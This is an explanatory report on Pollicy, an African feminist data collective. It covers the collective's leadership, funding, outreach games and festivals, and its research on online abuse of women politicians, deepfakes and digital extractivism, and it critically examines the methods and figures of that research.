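# Pollicy: an African feminist collective's work on AI, data and online abuse

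## What is Pollicy, and who leads it?

Pollicy is a feminist collective that studies how data and digital technology affect people in Africa, especially women. Its name joins "opinion polling" and "policymaking". It has its headquarters in Kampala, Uganda, and a second office in Nairobi, Kenya. Its members are technologists, data scientists, artists and academics. They publish research, train politicians and journalists, comment on draft laws, and turn much of what they learn into games, murals, podcasts and exhibitions. Their subjects range from the online abuse of women to the regulation of artificial intelligence. *The Cost of Candidacy*, for example, studies online abuse of women in elections in Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire.

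Two terms come up throughout Pollicy's work. Afrofeminism (Pollicy also writes "Afro-feminist") is feminist thought that starts from African women's experience and from the effects of colonial rule. Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, hold, use and profit from data. Pollicy argues that choices about data are choices about power, and that African women have had too small a part in making them. Irene Mwendwa, who signed Pollicy's *2024 annual report* as executive director, wrote there that feminist data governance is "not a technical fix, it is a political act".

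### From public services to feminist data work

On its archived website, Pollicy originally described itself as a technology consulting and development firm that wanted to improve government services. It used the language of business, treating government as a company, citizens as its customers and data as "business intelligence". It saw the problem as a shortage of information. Many African states, it said, lacked even basic figures on births and deaths, and so could not plan well.

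By the 2024 annual report, the problem had changed. Mwendwa asked whose interests data serves, who benefits from it and who loses out. Even a government with excellent figures could do badly on those questions.

The change was gradual. The archived site already listed a study of how African feminist movements use data, alongside an anti-trafficking platform and a project on public services in Kampala. Pollicy's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) called the firm a "feminist collective", and its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) listed Afro-feminism first among five core values. In her farewell essay, *Reflecting on My Journey as Founder and Leader*, founder Neema Iyer (2023) wrote that learning about feminist principles for the internet and working with other feminists in the field had reshaped the group's outlook. AI became a separate subject of Pollicy's work in 2022, when it began drafting policy frameworks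 with Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public funder of research. A handbook on governing AI followed in 2023.

Pollicy still has its older aim of helping African governments base decisions on data. This is the first goal of the strategic plan that took effect in 2024, which now also calls for equitable rules on data. Numun Fund, which finances feminist technology groups and has supported Pollicy, calls it a "feminist civic technology collective", and that hybrid label is probably the most accurate.

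Accounts differ on when Pollicy was founded. On its website, Pollicy gives 2016 as the year it was founded and registered, and it also dated its beginning to 2016 in an April 2026 zine. Iyer gives 2017 in her essay, which fits the seventh anniversary that staff celebrated in 2024. Pollicy may have registered in 2016 and begun regular work a year later, but this is a guess.

The zine also names seven "core countries": Uganda, Kenya, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Zimbabwe, South Africa and, unexpectedly, Australia. The list is a poor guide to where projects take place. The Future of Work programme, one of the largest, trains women in the media to deal with online threats. It works through local partners in Uganda, Kenya, Cameroon, Tanzania, Senegal, Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and only the first three are core countries.

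### Leadership

Iyer, a technologist and artist, ran Pollicy from its founding until the summer of 2023. She drew the artwork for many of its reports and wrote storylines for its games. She also worked with the Stanford Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society on digital extractivism, her term for using digital systems to take value from people and places in ways that resemble colonial extraction. She had left Uganda by early 2019 and managed the organisation from abroad, while colleagues in Kampala split their time between home and the office.

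On 1 August 2023 Iyer handed over to Mwendwa, a Kenyan lawyer who had been Pollicy's director of strategic initiatives. Mwendwa had worked on VOTE: Women, a programme that teaches digital skills to women in politics. In 2022 it trained 40 women leaders from Uganda and Tanzania. Iyer said Mwendwa was chosen for her feminist background, contacts and knowledge of funders, and added that Kenya was an important market for digital work. Iyer stayed on as an adviser and board member, a role she expected to be "small and distant".

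Research leadership has been steadier. The archived site lists Bonnita Nyamwire as research manager, and the 2022 annual report lists her as co-director of research.

Who leads Pollicy in late 2026 is less certain, but the most recent evidence points to Iyer. Mwendwa was still executive director when the 2024 annual report came out, probably in early 2025, since the report describes a project starting that May as upcoming. In April 2026, TechCabal's long profile *Irene Mwendwa wants to prove the internet's design is a women's rights issue* described her current work on how online platforms deal with African governments and on women political leaders, but did not mention Pollicy. In August 2026, *Zanzibar hosts three-day Data Tamasha Africa 2026*, in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen, quoted "Pollicy Executive Director Neema Iyer" at the opening of the collective's annual gathering.

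One newspaper report is weak evidence, since a journalist can easily give a founder her old title. But Iyer was speaking for a host organisation at its own event, which makes a mistake less likely. Open Government Partnership's *Irene Mwendwa*, a profile on the site of an international body that promotes transparent government, lists Mwendwa in the post, but it is undated and may be old. Iyer is therefore the last documented holder, as of August 2026. It is unclear whether she has returned permanently or is filling in.

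### Games, gatherings and a museum

Much of Pollicy's output is for people who will never read a research report. *Digital SafeTea*, for example, is an interactive fiction game played in a web browser. The player reads a scene and decides what a character should do, and the story branches according to the choice. Each of the three characters comes from a different African setting and meets the kinds of threats that women face online. The player learns basic digital safety by making these decisions, and a bad one does the player no harm. Iyer and her colleagues produced the game in several languages.

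According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Using evidence to improve lives in Uganda*, Pollicy took its research on online violence to Uganda's electoral commission, women's groups, the media and the association of women members of parliament. It also developed a range of training courses, with the game *Digital SafeTea* as the flagship. In 2024, Pollicy and the parliamentary association helped shape recommendations for covering online violence in Uganda's Sexual Offences Bill. The foundation is one of Pollicy's funders, so its account is favourable. Only a follow-up of players could show whether they behave more safely after the game.

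Two other games apply the same idea to different problems. In *Choose Your Own Fake News*, the player plays as ordinary East Africans and sees how false stories spread. *Where Is My Data?* is a card game about privacy, and Pollicy reused its name as the title of its 2024 annual report.

Pollicy's largest event is a yearly gathering, called DataFest Africa for most of its history. It began as DataFest Kampala, held on 6 and 7 March 2019 according to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital-rights groups. The theme that year was the use of data in decision-making. In 2022 the gathering had events in four Ugandan towns and cities as well as in Lagos and Dar es Salaam. In 2023 the main event moved to Nairobi, where 215 people attended in person and 747 joined online.

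In a competition before the 2023 edition, eight teams and one individual, with mentors from partner organisations, turned data on subjects such as air quality and gender-based violence into charts, maps and dashboards, and presented them to judges in Kampala. The winning team, SafeBangle, received $1,000 for a project on intimate partner violence. At the main event, Pollicy and its partners launched a manifesto calling for, among other things, feminist tools for collecting data and for holding online abusers to account.

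DataFest now draws a broader audience than its feminist programme might suggest. Patricia Ainembabazi of CIPESA, a digital-policy group in Kampala, took part in the October 2025 edition and wrote that the event brings together government, donors, students and private industry, among others (Ainembabazi, 2025, *Advancing African-Centred AI is a Priority for Development in Africa*). In 2026 DataFest merged with a Tanzanian festival (APC, *Data Tamasha Africa 2026*), and Pollicy now runs the combined event with Tanzania Data Lab. The first joint edition opened in Zanzibar on 19 August with more than 300 delegates from 30 countries, according to a report that day (Lwanji, 2026, *Africa Data Festival brightens Zanzibar with a 30-nation attendance*).

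Zanzibar's technology minister told the opening session that the forum would attract investment, but Pollicy had planned it as a place to test new data tools against "regulatory, social, and feminist accountability frameworks", according to its *Terms of Reference for Data Tamasha Africa 2026 Curators* (2026). In the same document, Pollicy sought five volunteers to help design the sessions, for up to ten hours of unpaid work over three months, with travel and accommodation covered.

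The Afro-Feminist Data Museum was one of the five programme tracks in Zanzibar. Pollicy first opened the exhibition at the 2024 gathering in Nairobi. It uses art to present data about African women and to raise questions about who controls it. *ZAWADI*, one of the first exhibits, was a mixed-media work about African women's contributions to digital spaces. It used augmented reality, which lays digital images over a view of the real object.

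Pollicy also runs a fellowship for students and young professionals who want to learn how to use technology for public purposes. It had five fellows in 2024, from Uganda, Kenya and Cameroon, and their topics included who owns Uganda's telecoms operators and what young people think of AI. Two of them, Rashid Kisejjere and Wanjiku Maina, are also on that year's list of new employees.

### Money and independence

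Most of Pollicy's income comes from grants. Its accounts show income of 2.41 billion in 2022 and 3.54 billion in 2023, a rise of 47%. These figures are presumably in Ugandan shillings, which would make them roughly $650,000 and $950,000. The largest funders in 2022 were Hivos, a Dutch development organisation (about 18% of income), and the Open Society Foundation (about 15%). In 2023, fourteen programme grants made up nine-tenths of income, and funders included the Ford and Hewlett foundations and the International Development Research Centre.

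Some of Pollicy's money came from the United States government. USAID, the American aid agency that Washington closed in 2025, paid for a pilot study of online abuse in Kenya. The National Endowment for Democracy, which depends on Congress for its budget, provided 12% of Pollicy's income in 2022. The 2024 annual report gives no figure for losses from the aid cuts and names no project that ended because of them, but the board discussed how "changing geopolitics" would affect the financing of digital projects, and the staff wrote of "difficult financial times". The annual gathering still took place in 2025 and 2026.

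Pollicy's ties to Meta raise a different problem, because Pollicy studies the abuse of women on social media and Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Two Facebook companies, one Irish and one British, together paid Pollicy 280 million in 2022. This was about 12% of Pollicy's total income and two-thirds of its consultancy income, a label that suggests fees for client work rather than grants. Iyer has also sat on Meta's women's safety board. Pollicy named no Facebook company among its funders for 2023, although the itemised sums for that year fall about 6% short of the printed total.

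Pollicy has been open about the connection. It listed the payments in its accounts, and its website credits Facebook and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, among other funders and partners, with helping to sharpen its ideas. On the same page, Pollicy complains that large foreign technology companies have come to dominate African markets by taking advantage of weak regulation, so the funding did not stop it from criticizing the industry in general. In her farewell essay, Iyer wrote about fundraising, including how hard it is for a newcomer to win over traditional donors, but she did not address the question of Meta.

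A platform company has good reason to prefer advice that teaches women to protect themselves over advice that would force it to change its product. Pollicy gives both kinds. *Digital SafeTea* trains users, and the Zanzibar programme's agenda included platform accountability. If Meta's money had any effect, it would most likely be on the balance between the two, which would be harder to detect than a more obvious influence.

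## What has Pollicy found about the abuse of African women online?

Pollicy first studied online gender-based violence against ordinary internet users, then against politicians. The term means abuse, threats, sexualised attacks or exposure directed at someone online because of their gender. Researchers asked women what had happened to them in the first study, but mostly counted what other people wrote to politicians in the election studies. The figures do not form a trend because the survey gives shares of women and the election studies give shares of accounts.

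### The five-city survey

*Alternate Realities, Alternate Internets* (Iyer, Nyamwire and Nabulega, 2020) reports on face-to-face interviews with 3,306 women in Addis Ababa, Nairobi, Kampala, Dakar and Johannesburg. The women were aged 18 to 65, though most were under 36, and all went online at least once a week. The researchers used convenience sampling, meaning they interviewed women they could easily reach instead of choosing them at random. They also held focus groups and longer interviews with women who had suffered abuse.

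Of the women surveyed, 28.2% said they had experienced online violence. The most common forms were sexual harassment (36%), offensive name-calling (33%) and stalking (27%), and 71% of incidents took place on Facebook. One person was responsible in 57% of cases, and several people in 23%.

Two-thirds of the abused women blocked the perpetrator, 14.5% deleted or deactivated an account, and 12.2% stopped using a digital service. Only 12.4% reported the abuse to the platform. This was about 115 women across five countries, so the figures on how platforms responded are uncertain. In Uganda, 57% of reported incidents went unresolved. In Kenya, a third of the women who reported abuse got a reply but no action. Platforms took the content down in up to 75% of the cases in Senegal, but very few women there had reported anything.

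The police were little help. Officers laughed at some women, insulted others, or told them to come back if things got worse. In Uganda, 95% of respondents knew of no law that protected them. One Ethiopian woman went to the state telecoms company and the national cybersecurity agency about information shared on Telegram without consent. The telecoms staff said they could do nothing because the channel's administrator was unknown and kept changing his username.

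Tougher laws may not be the answer either. Stella Nyanzi, a Ugandan academic, spent 16 months in prison under the Computer Misuse Act over a Facebook post that insulted the president. Women in the Ugandan focus group complained that the same law did nothing for them.

Iyer and colleagues wrote that the 28.2% figure did not describe women in each country as a whole, because they had interviewed only regular internet users in big cities. They added that convenience sampling could have pushed the figure up or down. Later accounts overgeneralised the figure. The National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy and supported Pollicy's next two studies, reported the result as "one in three women in Uganda". Pollicy's own Kenya report applied the 28.2% to African women living in the five countries.

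Iyer and colleagues cited a 2018 Amnesty International survey of 4,009 women in richer countries, 23% of whom reported online abuse. The two results are close, but the samples differ so much that this may be a coincidence. Neither result shows whether women fare worse than men, so Pollicy had to collect data on both men and women to find out.

### Candidates in Uganda and Kenya

Uganda's January 2021 election offered a good opportunity to study online abuse, because pandemic rules banned large rallies and pushed campaigns online. For *Amplified Abuse*, Kakande, Achieng and colleagues (2021) set out to monitor 336 candidates but could not find that many who were active on social media. They kept the campaign accounts with at least one comment and added women running for councillor and mayor to balance the numbers, ending up with 76 women and 76 men. The sample also included 50 accounts belonging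 to ministers, journalists and influencers.

Over two months, researchers collected about 370,000 Facebook comments and Twitter replies and used a program to score each one as positive, negative or neutral. The program was built for English, and the 157,822 texts it marked as neutral included insults in Ugandan languages. Research assistants therefore read the neutral and negative texts, using a list of abusive words that Pollicy had drawn up with women's and technology groups. They labelled half of the data by hand and trained a model on those labels to label the rest.

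In *Byte Bullies*, Kakande, Nyamwire and colleagues (2023) repeated the study for Kenya's August 2022 election. They followed 268 candidates' accounts for a month on either side of the vote, using a model that handled English and Swahili, and interviewed 29 women leaders. The table gives the share of candidates' accounts that received each kind of abuse. "Sexual" covers comments about a person's gender, sexual acts or anatomy. In the Ugandan study, "trolling" covered any hostile comment that didn't fit another category.

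| Kind of abuse | Uganda 2021, women / men | Kenya 2022, Facebook, women / men | Kenya 2022, Twitter, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 18% / 8% | 25.7% / 1.3% | 43.1% / 1.5% |
| Insults and hate speech | 34% / 38% | 21.4% / 13.9% | 58.8% / 22.1% |
| Trolling | 50% / 41% | 45.7% / 27.8% | 62.8% / 60.3% |
| Body shaming | 14% / 11% | – | – |
| Satire | 27% / 43% | – | – |
| Disinformation | – | 32.9% / 20.3% | 45.1% / 23.5% |

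Pollicy's best-supported finding is that women candidates receive more sexual abuse online than men do. The gap is modest in Uganda, at about 14 women against 6 men. It is much larger in Kenya, where the Twitter percentages are consistent with 22 of 51 women and one of 68 men, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain. The summary of the Kenyan study, Pollicy's *Byte Bullies* (2023), wrongly calls sexual violence the most predominant form of abuse against women candidates. The study's own figures show that trolling was more common on both platforms, but sexual abuse stands out because hardly any men received it.

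In the Ugandan data, men received 84% of the Twitter replies and 86% of the negative ones, while women received 73% of the Facebook comments and 77% of the negative ones. On each platform, the share of negative responses each group received was roughly in line with its share of all responses, so the data do not show that women drew more hostility overall. Women were attacked more often over sex and their bodies, and men more often through satire and hate speech.

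Pollicy also found that women who used social media more received more abuse, and it reported the same pattern on its Kenyan dashboard. If one abusive comment is enough to count an account as abused, accounts that receive more comments are more likely to be counted, even if each comment is equally likely to be abusive. A rate per thousand comments would show whether more active women also receive a higher proportion of abusive comments.

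The Kenyan claim that abuse was linked to losing is weaker still. According to the summary, 77.4% of the women who lost had faced trolling, yet only 45.7% of all the women on Facebook had. The first figure makes more sense if it means that about three-quarters of the trolled women lost, which would be unremarkable because most candidates lose. In Uganda, Kakande and colleagues found no significant difference between winners and losers.

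Both studies probably miss some of the worst abuse. The Kenyan women said harassment came mainly from local WhatsApp and Facebook groups, but the researchers had collected comments from candidates' own accounts. The studies also miss women who had already left social media. A Pollicy researcher wrote in Rest of World's *New study suggests how harassment keeps women politicians offline in Uganda* that women candidates were "almost entirely absent from Twitter" and that abuse might be one reason. Some Kenyan interviewees had closed accounts or taken breaks. But Kakande and colleagues also pointed to illiteracy, language barriers and poor rural connections in Uganda, and the data cannot separate these causes.

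Estimates also depend heavily on how abuse is defined. The Kenyan report cites a 2019 NDI finding that 3.6% of politically active women in Kenya had experienced abuse on Twitter. Three years later, Pollicy found sexual abuse alone on 43% of women candidates' accounts. The difference is more likely due to a change in method than to a twelvefold rise in abuse.

By contrast, an independent study from Tunisia, *Comparing Gendered Exposure and Impact in Online Election Violence* (Holm, Bjarnegård and Zetterberg, 2024), found few attacks on candidates on Facebook and no gendered pattern in who received them. In interviews, however, candidates described the problem as widespread, and its effects appeared to differ by gender. Tunisia may simply be different from Kenya, but the result is still a reason not to use interviews to estimate how common abuse is, or comment counts to estimate how much it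 hurts.

### "The Cost of Candidacy"

For its 2026 study of Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire, Pollicy followed women throughout 2025, when both countries held elections. It also widened the group to include women human rights defenders.

The researchers held focus groups with 16 women in Tanzania and 20 in Côte d'Ivoire, partly to learn which platforms mattered. They learned that Instagram mattered in Tanzania and Facebook in Côte d'Ivoire. They searched those two platforms and X for women politicians and defenders, and checked each profile to confirm whose it was. They found more accounts through the follower lists of parties, government bodies and broadcasters, and added some party accounts for context. The total was 174 accounts, although the country figures of 120 and 49 add up to 169.

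They then collected more than 100,000 posts and comments and translated the Swahili and French ones into English. The team used three ready-made language models to classify the sentiment of each text, and also analysed the texts for emotion and abuse.

Personal attacks and insults were the main form of harmful content in Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire in every phase of the year. Attackers targeted women's bodies, sexuality, marital status and childbearing, and took over campaign hashtags to do it. The number of posts nearly tripled during Tanzania's election period and surged similarly in Côte d'Ivoire. Pollicy concluded that abuse predictably intensifies before elections, changes character during campaigns and continues afterwards in another form.

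The rise in posts is weak evidence for that conclusion, because elections increase political talk of every kind. The rate of abuse rises only if abuse makes up a larger share of that talk. Even if the share stayed the same, the women targeted would see three times as many insults.

The dates are a bigger problem. Pollicy's "election period" for Tanzania ran from 1 July to 1 October, but the country voted on 29 October, as BBC Media Action's *How do social and gender norms influence youth and women’s participation* (2026) records. The "post-election" phase therefore includes the final weeks of the campaign, the vote, and the violent state response to protests that International IDEA's *African democracy at the crossroads* (2025) describes. Some of the abuse that seems to have persisted after Tanzania's election may have happened before or during the vote.

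The sample cannot show how common abuse is among women in politics because it favours women who are already prominent. The lists of politicians that the study cites cover office-holders, namely members of the Ivorian government and Tanzania's delegation to a regional parliament. The study also lacks the matched group of men that made the Kenyan results striking. Pollicy warns that the women's experiences varied and "cannot be generalized".

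Automated classification adds further errors. The Ugandan study had already shown that an English-language tool can miss insults in local languages. Translating everything first partly solves this, but translation can lose slang and sarcasm. Sentiment is also a poor measure of abuse, because an angry post about fuel prices is negative and a leering compliment may count as positive. The finding about insults is more reliable than any exact percentage, because scattered errors are less likely to change a ranking that holds in both countries and every phase.

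The data doesn't include TikTok, which could be a large gap. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, describes a Ugandan study of nearly a million posts from the second half of 2025, more than 800,000 of which came from TikTok. If Tanzanians use TikTok even roughly as much, Pollicy missed most of the conversation.

### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are synthetic videos, images or recordings that convincingly imitate real people. In the 2026 election study, Pollicy argues that they do harm far out of proportion to the effort of making them, and that the harm continues after the election.

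*The Evolving Role of Deepfakes in Shaping Gendered Disinformation Targeting Women* (Nyamwire and Iyer, 2026) has the best detail. It draws on monitoring by partner groups in Uganda, Cameroon, Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire. In one Ugandan case, a video appeared to show a young woman seeking a youth seat in parliament in a compromising situation. Her supporters said someone had put her face on another person's body. Her critics replied that she had leaked the video herself to get attention. Nyamwire and Iyer treat the video as AI-generated but cite a campus news site, not a forensic test. The case shows why a denial does so little good, since critics can respond with a new accusation.

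In another case, a university student pleaded guilty to making and sharing a TikTok clip that used AI to imitate the voice of Uganda's speaker of parliament. In the clip, the speaker appeared to attack the president for apologising to the Buganda kingdom while ignoring atrocities elsewhere. It spread days before she collected nomination forms for a senior post in the ruling party. A third woman, also a senior politician, had to deny that she was the gravely ill patient in manipulated pictures. Commenters had said that she should die, or that she had late-stage HIV.

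Global Voices' *Women politicians face tech-facilitated violence in Uganda's 2026 elections* (2026) also reports deepfakes and AI-made images of women candidates, so the problem is real, but these individual cases don't show how common it is. Much of the abuse in the Cameroonian material didn't require AI. People accused women candidates of embezzlement and of affairs with officials, and mocked them for being single. One candidate, an entrepreneur, left the race to escape the attacks. Generative AI seems to have made an old kind of smear easier to produce and more convincing, though such smears are still effective without it.

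Nyamwire and Iyer also say the main aim of such disinformation is to silence women. Monitoring can show what people posted and sometimes what happened next, but motives are much harder to establish. In the speaker's case, rivalry inside the party would explain the timing just as well.

### A scorecard for seven countries

Pollicy has also tried to measure the conditions that women face online. Nyamwire and Tsandzana (2024), in *Afrofeminist Internet Scorecard*, rate Uganda, Kenya, Tanzania, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mozambique, Cameroon and Senegal on nine subjects:

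- access to the internet
- online safety and security
- data privacy
- representation and inclusion in technology
- freedom of expression
- creating and owning content
- online economic opportunities
- digital skills
- advocacy on technology

Each indicator gets a score from 1 ("missing") to 5 ("exceeds minimum standards"). The scores come from partner organisations' judgements and a review of published documents. Pollicy first consulted 128 people, between 12 and 22 in each country, then checked the findings with its partners. It intends partners to update the scores every year.

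Kenya had better infrastructure, cheaper internet and effective cybersecurity laws, though mostly people in cities benefited. Cameroon and Mozambique had made promising starts on cybersecurity and privacy law. In all seven countries, rural women found it harder to get online, and harassment was pervasive. Many had cybersecurity laws, but these took little account of gender and the authorities applied them selectively.

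The scorecard is more useful for lobbying a government than for ranking countries, because different partners may disagree about what deserves a 3. The scale also rewards effort, with the lowest score for countries where nobody is doing meaningful work and the highest for those with major investments and successful policies. A government could move up by passing several good laws while women received as much abuse as before. Yearly scores would be more informative alongside a repeat of the 2020 survey with proper random sampling.

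### What Pollicy does and asks for

Pollicy's practical work has mostly been training, including the VOTE: Women programme for politicians and the game *Digital SafeTea*. More recently it has designed a chatbot with women in Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire. Pollicy's *Co-creating a Digital Support Chatbot for TFGBV Survivors* (TFGBV means technology-facilitated gender-based violence) explains that existing services concentrate on offline violence or on reporting and referrals, while the chatbot is meant to give immediate emotional support. The 2020 interviews clearly show the need for such support. One Ethiopian woman described attempting suicide and said her parents could not find a specialist. The interviews also show how much could go wrong if a chatbot mishandled a conversation.

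Its recommendations have come to place more weight on institutions. The Ugandan report began with digital safety and literacy training for women politicians, followed by a dedicated team of experts to help with hacking, leaked images and other attacks. After the Kenyan study, Pollicy asked for changes to the electoral code of conduct and the Political Parties Act so that they would cover online disputes. In 2026 it made these demands:

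- Election bodies and governments should build digital safety into election planning and submit internet shutdowns to independent oversight.
- Platforms should pay for moderation in local languages and respond quickly to AI-generated abuse.
- Parties should adopt codes of conduct and fund support for women candidates.
- Donors and civil society should monitor whole election cycles and pay for tools that detect abuse in Swahili, French and other languages.

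Pollicy wants more women to campaign online because social media is cheaper than rallies or airtime, but its own figures link heavier use with more abuse. Training can teach a candidate to block people and protect her accounts, but it can't do much about strangers who make sexual comments in public, the kind of abuse where the gap between women and men in Kenya was widest. The evidence supports the demands on platforms and parties better than it supports training.

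It is unclear whether they would work. ALIGN's *Online violence against women in politics* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 specialists in gender and politics about how parties respond to online abuse. It found that many parties and professionals were still learning what is effective, and that many proposed solutions came from experience with offline violence. Attendance figures for Pollicy's VOTE: Women training do not show whether participants stayed online longer or coped better than women without the training. In 2020, Iyer and colleagues complained that most digital safety courses leave women to protect themselves, and that few programmes try to stop the abusers.

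## Who gains from African data and digital labour, in Pollicy's view?

Pollicy argues that technology companies and investors outside Africa keep most of the gains, while Africans supply data, cheap labour and minerals. *Automated Imperialism, Expansionist Dreams* (Iyer, Achieng and colleagues, 2021) makes the fullest case for this. It treats platforms' poor moderation of African languages, which makes it easier to abuse women online, as one part of a much larger transfer of wealth.

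### Digital extractivism

Iyer calls this transfer digital extractivism because it resembles colonial extraction. Colonial companies usually owned the mine or plantation, but a technology company can profit from a distance by controlling the software, the network or the terms of the contract.

From published literature and interviews with experts, Iyer and colleagues identified nine forms:

| Form | How others gain at Africans' expense | Main case |
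|---|---|---|
| Digital labour | Companies hire where wages are low and legal protection is weak | Call centres in South Africa |
| Illicit financial flows | Companies earn money in Africa but pay little or no tax there | Uber's network of about 50 Dutch shell companies |
| Data extraction | Companies collect personal data and profit from it, often through advertising | Facebook's Free Basics, a free but limited internet service |
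| Natural resource mining | Minerals leave as ore and come back as expensive devices | Coltan from the Democratic Republic of Congo |
| Infrastructure monopolies | Foreign suppliers build and dominate the networks | Huawei, which built 70% of Africa's 4G networks |
| Digital lending | Lenders take data from borrowers' phones and charge high interest | Opera's loan apps in Kenya |
| Funding structures | Investors favour foreign founders, and profits go abroad | Jumia, an online retailer incorporated in Berlin |
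| Beta testing | Organisations try out technology on people who cannot easily refuse | Biometric registration of refugees |
| Platform governance | Foreign companies set the rules for speech and enforce them badly | Facebook during Ethiopia's unrest in 2020 |

Data labelling is a form of digital labour in which workers mark up images or text so that a machine-learning system can learn from them. The outsourcing firm Samasource (now Sama) paid $9 a day for this in 2018. The client gets training data for products that may earn billions, but the workers often don't know what they are helping to build, so they can't judge what to ask for. The gap between their wages and the product's revenue doesn't measure how much of the value they created, because engineers and computing power contribute too.

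Facebook's treatment of content moderators is better evidence of unfairness. It paid moderators in the United States at least $1,000 each for psychological harm, and more to those diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. Moderators elsewhere got nothing, although some worked in worse conditions. The payments came from a legal settlement, so the difference partly reflects who could sue.

Digital lenders gain both interest and personal data from their customers. Their apps read a borrower's contacts, location, call records and messages to estimate the chance of repayment, and the lender may reuse this data for advertising or to shame a late payer in front of friends and relatives. The borrower gets quick cash without collateral, which a bank would probably have refused. Some Kenyan lenders lent to people without checking whether they could repay, in order to train their algorithms on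 the results.

Iyer and colleagues report interest rates of 365% to 876% on loans from Opera, a company based in Norway. These are probably annual rates. The lower one would then be 1% a day, so someone who borrowed $20 for 30 days would repay $26. The figures come from Hindenburg Research, a short seller, which profits when shares in the companies it criticises fall.

The estimate that Africa loses $50 billion to $80 billion a year to tax avoidance covers the whole economy, not just digital business. Iyer and colleagues also repeat a newspaper's claim that a white founder is 47,000% more likely to get funding in Kenya than in the United States. They don't show the calculation, and the ratio may mostly reflect how few white people live in Kenya. Their cases show how extraction can happen, but nobody has calculated how much value leaves the continent this way.

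### How far does the colonial comparison go?

In Stanford HAI's interview *Neema Iyer* (2022), Iyer compared the rise of data to that of South African diamonds in the 1860s. African communities dug or farmed for distant buyers, and their own economies stayed weak. Salami (2024) draws a similar parallel between colonial rule and today's technology in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa’s future development*.

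The comparison explains some things well. Colonial railways carried goods to the ports but did little to connect African communities with each other. Free Basics, which had reached 28 African countries by July 2019, likewise gave people something useful on Facebook's terms. The company decided which websites were free and stored data on users' behaviour on its own servers.

It also helps explain why companies offer Africans worse terms. When WhatsApp changed its privacy policy in 2021, users in the European Union could opt out of the effects, while users in Africa and India had to accept the policy or leave. WhatsApp later said it had no plans to restrict people who had not accepted it.

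But unlike ore, data is not used up when a company copies it, so a Kenyan's loss is a missed share of the profit and any harm from misuse. Another difference is that colonial rulers took land and labour by force, whereas nobody forces a borrower to install a loan app.

Iyer and colleagues concede two of the best objections to their argument. The first is that digital work brings jobs to places with high unemployment, often at better pay than traditional work, and stricter labour rules might drive companies elsewhere. The second is that African companies also extract data.

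Pollicy replies to the first objection that people accept poor terms because the alternative is worse. This is convincing for refugees in Ethiopia, who had to give biometric data to get aid. It is less convincing for a call-centre worker who has other options, though a job can pay unfairly even if it leaves the worker better off.

Iyer and colleagues argue that African companies copy foreign practices because they need to compete or don't know the harms, and they call this a colonial legacy too. This argument is weak because, if extraction by both foreign and African companies counts as colonial, it is hard to see what would count against the theory. Weak laws and unequal bargaining power explain both kinds of extraction more simply.

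Their Ugandan example is also shaky. In an earlier report, Pollicy said the motorcycle-taxi company SafeBoda had "sold" customers' data to an American analytics firm. Iyer and colleagues later wrote that SafeBoda had shared the data without consent, and that the regulator had since cleared the company of wrongdoing.

Iyer's proposed remedy is "digital sovereignty", meaning African control over digital systems and data. Jani (2026), in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, argues from research in Kenya that sovereignty does not always bring greater autonomy and can sometimes deepen dependence. For example, a government might build a national data centre and then rely on one foreign supplier to run it. State control also does not necessarily give citizens control, especially where the state uses data to watch its opponents.

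### Too little data about women

Pollicy complains that companies take too much data from Africans and that governments collect too little about women. Gender data is broken down by sex or gender, or collected to show how women's and men's lives differ. Pollicy uses the term more strictly, requiring researchers to consider how social norms and their own methods have biased the results.

Iyer, Chair and Achieng (2021) studied how feminist movements in 20 African countries use data in *Afrofeminist Data Futures*. They held 20 interviews and four online focus groups, in English, French and Portuguese, and identified ten obstacles. Many groups lacked the skills or money to analyse data, and one had collected its own but had nobody who could process it. National surveys came out only every four or five years, officials and charities withheld their data, and donors demanded statistics but would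 not always pay for the research.

The researchers found participants partly through their own networks, so the study is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are. They take the size of the gap from a 2019 study by Data2X, a group that promotes gender data. That study found data broken down by sex for only 52% of the relevant indicators in 15 African countries.

One focus-group participant said such gaps arise when phone companies ask people registering a SIM card whether they are a man or a woman, but tell researchers they have no figures by sex.

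Suppose a ministry decides to take applications for farm grants by mobile internet because subscriptions have risen and it concludes that most farmers can apply. If most of the new subscribers are men, the ministry has made the grants harder for women to get, and it can't see the mistake in its figures. This could happen in Uganda, where the gap between men's and women's use of mobile internet was 48% in 2019. Publishing the phone companies' figures would only partly solve the problem. A woman may use a SIM card registered to her husband, so the ministry would also have to ask who controls the phone.

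In *Unlocking the Power in Gender Data*, Bobina (2024) studied gender statistics and data protection rules in Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya and Zambia, using 12 interviews and four focus groups with policymakers, lawyers, journalists, activists and people in business. Data broken down by sex was scarce. All four countries had data protection laws, but agencies often lacked the money, independence or expertise to enforce them. One interviewee said that after a data breach at a Zambian mobile-money company, people felt they were making up the response as they went along.

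Interviewees also worried that African laws copied the European Union's data protection regulation without considering local needs. A Kenyan policymaker asked who benefits when governments publish data freely and companies use it to build products they sell back to those governments.

Bobina acknowledges that most participants knew little about gender data or data governance, and that the findings can't be generalised. The interviews are therefore more useful for understanding how laws work in practice than for judging the state of each country's statistics.

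More data can also put women at risk. A trans activist told Iyer and colleagues that her movement needed data for society to count and accept it. A hostile government could use the same data to find the movement's members. Pollicy's demand for better gender data therefore makes sense only if there are also rules about who controls the data.

### Platform work

Pollicy's most systematic evidence on digital work comes from Fairwork, a project that rates working conditions on digital platforms. It is run from the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. Fairwork announced that the Ugandan team would be based at Pollicy, with Iyer as principal investigator and Bonnita Nyamwire as lead researcher.

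Fairwork scores each platform out of ten, with two points for each of five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A platform must earn the first point for a principle before it can earn the second. For pay, the first point requires proof that workers earn at least the minimum wage after costs such as fuel, and the second requires a living wage. Researchers study documents, ask managers for evidence and interview six to ten workers per platform. Reviewers from outside the country then score the evidence independently, and platforms can submit more evidence before the scores become final.

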